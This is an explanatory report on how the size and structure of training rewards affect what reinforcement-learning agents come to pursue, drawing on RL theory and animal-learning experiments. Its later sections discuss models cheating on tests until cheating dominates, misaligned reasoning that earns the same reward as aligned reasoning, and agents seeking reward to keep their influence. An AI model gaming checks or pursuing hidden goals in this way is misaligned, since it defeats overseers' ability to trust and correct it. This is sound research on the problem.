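# Does the size of a training reward change what a learned agent comes to value?

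## What reward size means and how learned values can be tested

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, code written by its designers returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it takes well-rewarded actions more often. Engineers have applied the method to games and robots, and developers now also use it to train large language models. For these models, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) describes, the reward may represent human preferences or the result of checking whether an answer is correct.

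Designers choose the size of each training reward. They might give 1 or 10 for a correct answer and −5 or −500 for a crash, and training code often rescales these numbers before they reach the learning algorithm. Designers make these choices mostly to keep training stable. To find out whether the choices also affect what the trained agent goes on to pursue, we first need to define "size" and decide what would count as evidence that an agent values one thing more than another.

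### From a reward to a change in behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine those probabilities. Policy-gradient algorithms change the parameters directly in response to reward.

Suppose an action brings a reward of 6. The figure alone does not show whether the choice was a good one, since another action might have brought 10. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, the reward expected in that situation, and what remains is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, while an advantage near zero leaves the policy almost as it was. In symbols:

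$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, Δθ for the change in them, η for a step size that the designer sets, A for the advantage, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The update is the product of η, A and the gradient of log π(a | s), which is the direction of parameter change that raises the action's probability fastest. Reward affects the update only through A. Because η and A are multiplied together, making the advantages ten times larger has the same effect as making the step size ten times larger.

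When there are only a few possible actions, the formula reduces to arithmetic. Each action has a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives how one update changes the logits. The logit of the chosen action rises by the step size times the advantage times one minus the action's probability. Every other logit falls by the step size times the advantage times that action's own probability. So if the chosen action already has a probability of 0.99, its logit rises by only a hundredth of the step size times the advantage, however large the reward.

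### Four meanings of reward size

A simulated rat faces three levers. One delivers nothing, for a reward of 0, another delivers a food pellet, for a reward of 3, and the third delivers juice, for a reward of 6. At the start, the policy presses each lever a third of the time, and the step size is 0.1. The baseline is then 3. One press of the juice lever has an advantage of 3, which adds 0.2 to that lever's logit, subtracts 0.1 from each of the other two logits, and raises the probability of juice from 33% to 40%. The table gives the same calculation after four different changes.

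| Change | Rewards (nothing, pellet, juice) | Baseline | Advantages | Probability of juice after one juice press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 3, 6 | 3 | −3, 0, +3 | 40% |
| Every reward multiplied by 10 | 0, 30, 60 | 30 | −30, 0, +30 | 91% |
| 100 added to every reward | 100, 103, 106 | 103 | −3, 0, +3 | 40% |
| Juice alone doubled | 0, 3, 12 | 5 | −5, −2, +7 | 50% |
| A batch of juice, juice and pellet, with its own mean as baseline | 0, 3, 6 | 5 | pellet −2, juice +1 | 36% |

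Multiplying every reward by the same factor multiplies every advantage by that factor. The best policy stays the same, but one press now moves the rat's policy most of the way to it. A step size of 0.01 would cancel the difference.

Subtracting a baseline removes any constant added to every reward. Without a baseline, one press of the juice lever, with a raw reward of 106, would raise the probability of choosing that lever above 99.9%, and one press of the empty lever, with a raw reward of 100, would do the same for the empty lever. These errors cancel over many presses from the same starting policy, so a baseline changes the variance of the estimated gradient but not its expected value, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. An added constant is harmless only where the agent cannot change how often it collects it. If an agent receives an extra 100 for every step in a maze, for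 example, its best policy is to stay in the maze as long as possible.

Changing the relative size of two rewards has an effect that no change in step size can reproduce. When juice alone doubles from 6 to 12, the pellet still earns 3, but its advantage drops from 0 to −2, so pressing for the pellet now lowers the probability of pressing for it again from 33% to 29%. The doubling also raises the value of a one-in-three chance of juice from 2 to 4, making it worth more than a certain pellet.

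Spread depends on the rat's recent choices as much as on the reward scheme. In the last row of the table, the rewards are unchanged, but the batch contains two juice presses, so the advantage of each falls from 3 to 1. If every press in a batch gave juice, every advantage would be zero. Many algorithms also divide by the spread. *BNPO* (2025) gives the usual form, which is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) applies this to several answers to one prompt. In a batch with one press of each lever, the standard deviation is 2.45 and the juice press scores 1.22. It would still score 1.22 if every reward were multiplied by ten.

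The spread of rewards also governs how fast a policy learns when nothing rescales that spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow when a reward model, a network that scores outputs in place of a human judge, gives scores that vary little under the starting policy, even if those scores are accurate. The same reward model can produce a wide spread for one policy and a narrow one for another, so the designer cannot determine this kind of size from the reward function alone.

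### Why the training score does not reveal what an agent values

In this report, an agent values something if it has learned a lasting tendency to pursue or avoid that thing, and the tendency is visible outside the situations in which training rewarded it. This definition implies nothing about feelings. The agent's score is a poor guide to whether it has such a tendency.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned 0. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Running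 right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the score could not distinguish between the two goals, whether the coin was worth 1, 10 or 1,000. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more reliably.

The same difficulty about motives arises with language models. A model might exploit a flaw in a test because it tends to seek reward, or because its instructions seemed to allow it. In *Puria's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, Puria (2026) argues that a highly rewarded behaviour strengthens whichever motivation led to it, at the expense of the other motivations the model might have acted on. Puria presents this as a working framework, without an experiment, and adds that researchers cannot yet tell ahead of time whether an attempt to redirect reinforcement from one motivation to another has worked. If the framework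 is right, a bigger reward may strengthen a motivation that cannot be identified from the score.

In psychology, *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "learning" only for relatively permanent changes that support retention and transfer, and "performance" for what an observer can measure during training or just after it. It describes a 1930 experiment in which Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats into a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Its errors then fell at once to about the level of the rats fed throughout, which showed that it had been learning the maze before it got any food. An observer who stopped on day 10 would have concluded that the food had taught the route to the rats that always got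 it, but much of its effect was to give them a reason to use the route.

Learning can also continue unseen after performance reaches its ceiling. In 1929 Krueger had one group study lists of words until they could recall every one, and had a second group continue for the same number of trials again. The second group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later. Two agents with perfect scores could differ in the same way. Early learning theorists therefore treated the current rate or probability of a response as a measure of performance. They measured learning by how well the response resisted extinction or forgetting and how quickly it came back.

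A language model's behaviour depends on its context, the text in front of it, and its weights, the parameters that training changed. An instruction that promises a bonus may alter behaviour for one conversation without changing the weights. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) count a change as lasting only if it persists in a new conversation. They also separate abilities, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from dispositions, what it does when its abilities are intact. For example, if an agent's rewards were too small for it to learn to jump, it will miss a coin it has to jump to reach, but this isn't evidence about whether it would go for the coin if it could.

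### Four tests of a learned disposition

One test is to offer a choice that the agent never faced in training. An agent could find pellets worth 3 in some mazes and juice worth 6 in others, but never both in the same maze. Training would then reward it for reaching each, but never for choosing one over the other. Once it reaches both reliably, the baseline in each kind of maze matches the reward and both advantages are close to zero. If the agent then consistently chose juice when offered both, this would suggest that reward size had a lasting effect, but the preference could also have nothing to do with size. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The colour and shape had always appeared together and earned the same reward, so a difference in reward could not explain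 the preference for colour. Experiments on reward size therefore need to swap which outcome earns more between training runs.

A second test, the oldest in animal psychology, is extinction, which means stopping the reward and measuring how long the behaviour lasts. This test is harder to apply to machines. A network with frozen parameters will keep pressing a lever for ever after the reward stops, so learning has to continue during the test, and the result then depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms take their baseline from a critic, a learned predictor of future reward. If the critic predicts 6 and nothing arrives, each press has an advantage of −6. If it predicts 60, the advantage is −60 and, at the same step size, the behaviour disappears sooner. If the baseline is instead the mean of the batch, a batch of zeros gives advantages of zero and the pressing never declines. Slow extinction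 is therefore weaker evidence of attachment in a program than in a rat, unless the experimenter has equalised the size of the updates.

A third test is to put the agent in a new situation, as in CoinRun. Another game in Langosco and colleagues' study bears more directly on reward size. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra ones. Picking up a key had never earned any reward. An agent can therefore come to pursue a means to reward that earns nothing itself, so a list of reward sizes can leave out things the agent will pursue.

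The fourth test makes the outcome worse. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the lever's food and others an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, those with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the others. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite does not explain the result. The rats' pressing depended on the food's current value to them, which a record of past rewards could not explain.

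The test is run without food because rats can learn afresh from each unpleasant pellet, which can hide a habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had received an illness-inducing drug after eating the pellets pressed as much as the controls while no pellets came, and less once pellets came again. Their pressing without pellets was a habit, a response that a cue sets off whatever its outcome is now worth, and a rewarded test alone would have missed it. But finding no effect does not always show a habit, since an animal may continue some of its behaviour simply because it has not yet found out that the outcome is bad. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) had thirsty rats perform two actions in sequence for sugar water. One bout of illness after the sugar reduced the second action but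 not the first, which declined only in rats that had tasted the sugar again.

Schulz and Scheuber describe how to run devaluation on a trained AI agent. The experimenter sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and then tests the agent without feedback. They warn that behaviour alone is weak evidence in this test, because a network can solve such a simple task in many ways, and their own design relies on silencing the pathway that links cue to response.

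Unlike an animal, a machine can be copied exactly, so two copies could go through the same training with only the reward sizes different. Keeping everything else equal is hard, though. In the lever example, a tenfold multiplier raises the rat's chance of choosing juice from 33% to 91% in one press, and after that the two copies no longer have the same experiences. In an earlier experiment on whether it matters that rewards depend on one's own actions, Schulz and Scheuber had pairs of copies of a small language model carry out the same actions and receive the same number of rewards. A study of reward size needs similar matching to separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the experiences they lead to.

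There are four main views of what such experiments would find. The first is that scale makes no difference, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. The second is that a larger reward more strongly reinforces whatever produced the action, and so leaves a stronger disposition. The third is that size matters only relative to expectation, as contrast effects in animals suggest, so a reward of 6 has little effect on a learner that expects 6. The fourth is that small rewards can leave stronger attachments than large ones.

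## The view that reward scale makes no difference

On this view, a designer writes a reward function to rank behaviours, and the unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves an agent's best policy unchanged, just as a shopper buys the same things whether comparing prices in cents or dollars. If training with and without the multiplier ends in that same policy, the two agents will act alike everywhere, even in situations that neither met in training, so no test of their dispositions could distinguish them.

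### Multiplying every reward

Most reinforcement learning problems count later rewards for less than earlier ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A policy's score, J(π), is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. Multiplying every reward by a number c gives

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, c \, r_t\Big] = c\,J(\pi)$$

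The difference between the scores of any two policies is therefore c times what it was before. If c is positive, the better policy in every pair stays better, so the whole ranking stays the same.

Suppose a rat can take a pellet worth 3 at once or walk two steps to juice worth 6, with a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted value of the juice is 6 × 0.81, or 4.86, so the rat should walk. It should still walk if every reward is multiplied by 10 (48.6 against 30) or divided by 100 (0.0486 against 0.03). But if the reward for the juice falls to 3.5 and the pellet's stays at 3, the juice's discounted value is 2.84, and the rat should take the pellet.

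Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, describes multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c as a change in the "unit of measurement". The thesis gives the proof for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much discounted reward will follow each action in each situation. These estimates, called Q-values, are also multiplied by c, so the action with the highest estimate stays the same.

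Even the relative size of rewards is irrelevant in a task that never ends and pays either a good reward or a poor one at every step. Humphrys proves that the best policy for such a task is the same whatever the two numbers are. Rewards of 10 and 9 lead to the same choices as rewards of 10 and 0, because the best policy is the one that collects more of the good reward, with earlier steps counting for more. This result does not extend to tasks with three reward levels. For example, one path might pay 1 at every step, while another pays nothing for four steps, then one larger reward, then 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steady path is better if the larger reward is 6 and worse if it is 7.

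### Adding a constant

If every episode lasts 100 steps, adding 0.2 to each step's reward adds 20 to every policy's undiscounted score, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an extra reward preserves this ranking exactly when every policy would be optimal if the extra reward were the only one. A constant extra reward meets this condition when episodes have a fixed length, but not when the agent controls how long they last.

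The next table shows this for a maze whose exit is ten steps away. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode. The time limit is 100 steps, and there is no discounting.

| Reward per step | Leave on step 10 | Leave on step 100 | Never leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.1 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| −1, with the exit worth 10 | 0 | −90 | −100 |

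At −0.1 per step, the agent should exit as quickly as possible. At +0.1, it should wait until the last permitted step to exit. The last row multiplies every number in the first row by ten, and exiting quickly is still best. So adding 0.2 to the reward for each step can reverse what the agent learns to do, but multiplying every reward by ten can't.

Designers can make this mistake without deliberately adding anything. In imitation learning, a program often infers a reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains on it. Many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to whatever follows the end of an episode. This favours prolonging the episode if the inferred rewards are all positive, and ending it early if they are all negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias. *DERAIL*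 (2020) includes two small tasks that expose them. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards stopping early does badly on the +1 task but well on the −1 task, so testing on the −1 task alone would not reveal the bias.

In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested how adding a constant affects learning. The agent in the test controls access to a set of servers. Jobs arrive with one of four priorities, and accepting a job earns a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, while rejecting it earns 0. The researchers made five versions of the task by adding −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy was the same in all five,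 but ordinary Q-learning behaved substantially differently across them.

The reason is the size of the estimates. Adding a constant k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to every value, so with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 8 to the rewards adds 800 to every value. The algorithm has to learn this shared amount separately for each action, and errors in it can hide the small differences that decide which action is better. Reward centering subtracts a running estimate of the average reward before learning. On the unshifted task, with the same discount factor, it cut the typical size of the learned values from about 268 to 0.4, and it made learning about equally fast in all five versions. Naik and colleagues warn against using it on tasks where episodes end. In a maze that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, centering would turn every reward into zero and make all policies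 equally good.

The experiment supports the claim that rescaling rewards leaves the ranking unchanged, but it counts against the broader claim that reward scale makes no difference. Even with identical rankings, learning differed until the researchers changed the algorithm.

### Additions that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless additions. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and let each move from s to s′ earn an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T steps, the extras add up to

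$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The potential of an end state is zero by definition, and in an endless task the discount shrinks the first term towards zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so the optimal policies are the same with the extras as without them.

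Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) show what goes wrong when moving back does not cancel the bonus for moving forward. In the example, a bicycle loses 1 for every move and gains 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 and a move back loses 1. The bicycle can then gain 1 from every round trip, indefinitely, without reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 per position towards the goal, a move forward still gains 2 but a move back loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, the same as with no bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm met the problem in practice in 1998. They rewarded a bicycle-driving agent for heading towards its goal without penalising it for heading away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

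The theorem also explains why adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when a task can end. In an endless task, an added constant k is a shaping reward whose potential is −k/(1 − γ) in every state. If the task can end, the end state must have a potential of zero, so the formula requires an added reward of k/(1 − γ) on the final move. This equals the discounted total of the constants the agent would have received by continuing forever. Without it, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to delay the end. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) makes a similar correction in imitation learning by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends and counting that reward, discounted, for all the steps that would have followed.

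Ng and colleagues show that any addition outside this family can make the best policy worse in some environment. For a single known environment, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists every change that preserves the ranking of all policies: multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, potential-based shaping, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. These changes usually don't allow the relative size of two rewards to vary freely.

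Shaping can still change how an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values taken from the potential. The shaping rewards work like a change in the agent's initial expectations of future reward.

### What behaviour reveals about scale

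The same invariance appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. If a reward function fits the behaviour, so does that function multiplied by ten, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

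*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much each kind of evidence reveals about an agent's rewards. Choices between gambles reveal their relative size. If a rat maximises expected reward and is indifferent between a certain pellet and an even chance of juice or nothing, it must value juice twice as much as a pellet. But values of 3 for the pellet and 6 for juice predict this indifference as well as 30 and 60 do, and no further gambles would distinguish the two pairs.

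The choices of an agent that makes mistakes can reveal the scale of its rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that chooses by a softmax over its advantages, each multiplied by a number β that sets how consistently it picks the better action. If juice is worth 3 more than a pellet and β is 1, the agent picks juice 95% of the time. If the rewards are ten times larger, it almost never picks the pellet. An observer could therefore recover the scale from the error rate, but only if they knew β, because rewards ten times larger with a β of 0.1 also give 95%.

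This gives some support to the view that scale makes no difference. If valuing something means being disposed to pursue it, an agent that always acts optimally has an order of preference and, when its choices include gambles, proportions between its values, but no absolute strength of valuing. But this argument is about what we can learn from a finished policy, and the training that produced the policy may have depended on scale.

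### What the proof assumes

Even if the same policy is best at both reward scales, concluding that training produces the same agent requires several further assumptions. One is that training reaches the best policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms often don't guarantee this, and they suggest preserving the ranking of all policies for that reason. Multiplying the reward by a positive number preserves the ranking, but two learners that stop before reaching the best policy may stop at different places in it.

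The result most favourable to this view comes from *Small steps no more* (2025), which proves that the stochastic gradient bandit, a simple policy-gradient learner that faces the same choice repeatedly, converges to the best policy with probability 1 at any constant step size. Multiplying the reward in such an algorithm has the same effect as changing the step size, so the learner should also converge to it with any positive multiplier. Unlike the ranking proof, which concerns only an ideal, this result applies to an actual learning rule. However, it covers only a single repeated choice, and convergence in the limit does not determine how the agent behaves after the finite number of updates in real training.

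The best policy must also be unique, since the proof does not determine which of several equally good policies training will find. The objective must also contain only reward. The softmax agent fits this condition poorly, because it behaves much like an agent trained on reward plus a fixed-weight bonus for randomness, and larger rewards make such an agent's policy less random. A KL penalty, which lowers the objective as a language model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, likewise has less influence when every reward is larger.

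Finally, there must be only one learner. Humphrys's thesis describes a simulated house robot with several learners. The robot has to put out fires, pick up dirt, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and recharge at a plug. A separate Q-learning agent handles each goal, with its own senses and reward, and at every step each agent proposes a move for the body they share. Under Humphrys's W-learning scheme, the robot makes the move proposed by the agent that stands to lose most if another agent's move is chosen. Each agent learns its loss by comparing the reward it expected from its own move with what it gets when the robot follows another agent.

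Multiplying one agent's rewards doesn't change which move it prefers, but it multiplies what the agent loses by giving way to another. Suppose, using numbers from an example in a conference paper by Humphrys, that the fire agent expects 1.1 from going left and 1 from going right, while the dirt agent expects 0 from left and 0.9 from right. The fire agent would lose 0.1 by giving way and the dirt agent would lose 0.9, so the robot goes right. If the fire agent's rewards were ten times larger, it would lose 1 by giving way, and the robot would go left. Humphrys points out that if the wall-following agent had a reward of 1 and all the others had 0.001, the robot would spend all its time standing still in sight of a wall.

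Reward size made no difference in one version of the robot but mattered in another. In the first, a central controller learned from an overall score which of five agents to obey. Humphrys gave each agent a reward of 1 and said that any positive number would have taught each agent the same behaviour. That robot scored 13.6 points per 100 steps. In the second, eight agents competed by W-learning, and Humphrys had to search for reward sizes that worked well together. The best set gave 0.93 for dirt, 0.67 for putting out a fire and 0.01 for reaching the plug, and the robot scored 13.4. Dividing each agent's losses by the spread of its Q-values would have cancelled any multiplier on its rewards, but Humphrys rejected the idea because it would have left no easy way to make one goal more important than another.

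These contests do not contradict the proof. If every agent's rewards were ten times larger, all the losses would grow together and the same agents would win. Multiplying only the fire agent's rewards keeps them in the same proportion to each other, but makes them larger relative to the rewards of the robot's other agents. This distinction would matter for a neural network if different parts of it came to pursue different rewards, which is close to what Puria's framework of competing motivations supposes. Raising the reward for one task alone could then strengthen one part against the others, even if the best policy for each task stayed the same.

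## The view that reward size sets how strongly behaviour is reinforced

During training, reward affects the agent only by changing its parameters. A second view holds that the size of a reward therefore determines how much the agent changes after each experience, so larger rewards leave it with a stronger tendency to repeat whatever earned them. The proof that multiplying all rewards by the same factor is harmless does not cover this process, because it compares only finished policies.

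### Turner's account of reward

The best-known statement of this view is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that reward is a signal that changes the network, and suggests calling it a "cognition-updater". Turner thinks most practitioners wrongly treat it as a measure of how good an outcome is. Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The learning algorithm strengthens the computations behind that success, such as those that recognise rubbish, steer towards it and pick it up. The robot ends up tending to seek out rubbish, but the process doesn't require it to form any idea of the reward, let alone want it.

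On Turner's account, a reward of 3 for a pellet and 6 for juice affects how strongly each success reinforces the computations that led to it. The strength of the rat's final tendencies would also depend on how often it got each food, what its network was computing at the time and how much it had already learned. If rewards instead measured how good outcomes are, juice would be worth twice as much as a pellet, and a well-trained rat would have learned to value it that way.

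Turner has also described reward as a multiplier on the learning rate, which is another name for the step size. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithms this is literally true. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i R_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where τᵢ is one attempt and Rᵢ is its reward. The rewards are weights in a sum, so doubling the reward for one attempt doubles its contribution. Most current algorithms use the advantage as the weight instead.

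A reward the agent never receives has no effect, whatever its size. Turner imagines an agent for the video game StarCraft that could collect a reward of a million by triggering a glitch with 300 precise actions. The best policy would exploit the glitch, but a real agent would almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so the reward would not change the agent. Turner makes the same objection to theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy. Their conditions fail because real learners don't try everything. If the conditions held for people, learning would eventually send everyone across the world in search of the most rewarding drug.

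### The same path at a different speed

For a single choice among a few actions, we can work out exactly how this kind of learning changes a policy. Take a softmax policy with one logit θₐ for each action a, and let r̄ be the average reward under the current policy. A small increase in θₐ raises the probability of a at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers the probability of every other action b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each of these changes by the reward for that action and adding them up gives the effect on the average reward:

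$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big) = \pi(a)\,A(a)$$

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, start from the same formula. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

The formula includes an action's probability because the agent can learn from an action only when it takes that action. A rare action with a large advantage may therefore gain probability more slowly than a common action with a small one.

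Multiplying every reward by 5 multiplies every advantage by 5, so the logits pass through the same values in the same order, five times as fast. Changing the relative size of the rewards scales the logits' rates of change by different factors, so the policy follows a different path. The table shows how fast each probability changes at the start for the rat with three levers, with a step size of 1.

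| Rewards (nothing, pellet, juice) | Nothing | Pellet | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 0, 15, 30 | −1.67 | 0 | +1.67 |
| 0, 3, 12 | −0.56 | −0.22 | +0.78 |

The best policy is the same in all three rows. In the first two, the juice lever's gain comes entirely from the empty lever. In the third, two-sevenths of its gain comes from the pellet lever.

So after a fixed number of small, exact steps, a larger multiplier leaves a stronger tendency to press for juice, but longer training would have done the same. Mei and colleagues explain that late in training, the gap between the average reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The probability of choosing a worse action shrinks with it. Rewards five times larger would cut that probability to about a fifth, and so would five times as many steps. Longer training could not, however, reproduce the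 path in the third row.

### Large steps based on samples

In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the gradient from the actions the policy happens to take. If the steps are large, a few early results can determine what the policy tries next. To find out when this leads to a permanent mistake, Mei and colleagues ask how quickly an algorithm would commit to an action if it sampled nothing else. If the probability of choosing any other action after t updates falls in proportion to 1/t^α, the algorithm's "committal rate" is α. They prove that a rate above 1 for any inferior action leaves some chance that the policy never settles on the best one.

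The chance of sampling the same action forever is the product of its probabilities at every step. If the probability of doing something else shrinks like 1/t, this product is zero, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The policy is therefore certain to try something else eventually. If the probability shrinks exponentially, the sum is finite and the product stays above zero, so the policy may never try anything else.

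The plain softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of 1, because its updates shrink toward zero as the chosen action becomes more likely. Natural policy gradient, a variant that learns much faster when it has exact gradients, has an infinite committal rate. For a single choice, it divides the reward by the action's probability, multiplies by the step size, and adds the result to the action's logit, so its updates do not shrink to zero as the action becomes more likely.

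Suppose a rat that learns by natural policy gradient has two levers, starts with equal probabilities and uses a step size of 0.1 with no baseline. If the worse lever gives a reward of 1, the rat has about a 0.2% chance of pressing only that lever forever. If every reward is ten times larger, the chance is about 41%. Scaling up the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the rat far more likely to never learn it.

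Mei and colleagues prove this result only for natural policy gradient and a related method that normalizes the gradient, with positive, noise-free rewards. *Small steps no more* proved that the plain softmax policy gradient avoids the trap at any constant step size. But Mei and colleagues note that PPO, a widely used algorithm, builds on natural policy gradient, and they suggest that this helps explain why PPO's results vary so much with the random seed. They do not establish how PPO's limit on each update changes the risk.

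### Early leads between equal rewards

The proof in *Small steps no more* assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. In practice, many do. Two correct programs pass the same tests, and two motives can lead to the same program. When two actions are tied for the highest reward, they have the same advantage A, so the gap between their logits changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}{dt} = \eta\,A\,\big(\pi(1) - \pi(2)\big)$$

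A is positive as long as the policy still sometimes does something worse. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, proves that the ratio of the initially more likely action's probability to the other's then always rises, and calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

Suppose two methods of solving a problem each earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. At the start of training, the agent is twice as likely to use method A as method B.

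| Stage of training | Method A | Method B | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Failure down to 10% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Failure down to 1% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1% |

The ratio grows from 2 to 5 and then to 14, though the reward never favoured A. A reward of 100 would give the same figures. The difference between e^(−θ) for method B and e^(−θ) for method A stays constant throughout training. This difference determines how far A is ahead at each level of failure, and it does not depend on reward size.

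Reward size does matter when the updates come from samples. Suppose the rat has two juice levers worth 6 each and an empty lever, starts out equally likely to press any of them, and learns with a step size of 0.1. After it presses the left juice lever once, it has a 38% chance of pressing that lever next and a 31% chance of pressing the right one. With rewards ten times larger, the figures are 79% and 11%. Many rats show no preference between the juice levers on average, but each rat quickly develops one.

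Geodesic found the same effect of luck in simulations that began with the two best actions equally likely. Different runs ended with very different preferences, and the differences were larger with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. In this model, multiplying all rewards by the same number has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so larger rewards would make the final preference depend more on the first few samples.

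An action that starts out more likely can also hold back one that earns more. In another of Geodesic's examples, a model can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. While the average reward is still close to zero, honest solving pulls further ahead if it starts more than 1.25 times as likely as cheating. If cheating earned 2, honest solving would need to start more than 2.5 times as likely. This threshold depends on the ratio of the two rewards, so multiplying both by the same number would not change it. With exact updates, the lead is temporary in either case, because the advantage of honest solving falls to zero as the average reward approaches 0.8. Cheating then takes over if training continues for long enough.

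### Motives that earn the same reward

Geodesic applies the same mathematics to what goes on inside a model. Its toy agent has three ways of thinking: ineffective, aligned and misaligned. The last two do equally well in training but lead to different behaviour in a new situation. Runs that began with different mixtures of these two had identical training curves, but only the run that began with more aligned thinking behaved well in the new situation. A larger reward would have strengthened both ways of thinking together. Geodesic presents the toy example as an aid to intuition and says it doesn't prove that language models learn in the same way.

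The behavioral selection model makes a more general version of the argument. It treats an agent's behaviour as the product of many competing patterns of thought, each of which gains influence when it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Very different patterns can earn the same reward. An agent might want reward for its own sake, have some long-term goal and seek reward because doing well in training helps it keep its influence, or have a patchwork of narrow drives that together produce the same actions. Reward cannot then explain which of these the agent ends up with. That depends on what the network had learned beforehand and on which pattern is simpler or quicker to use.

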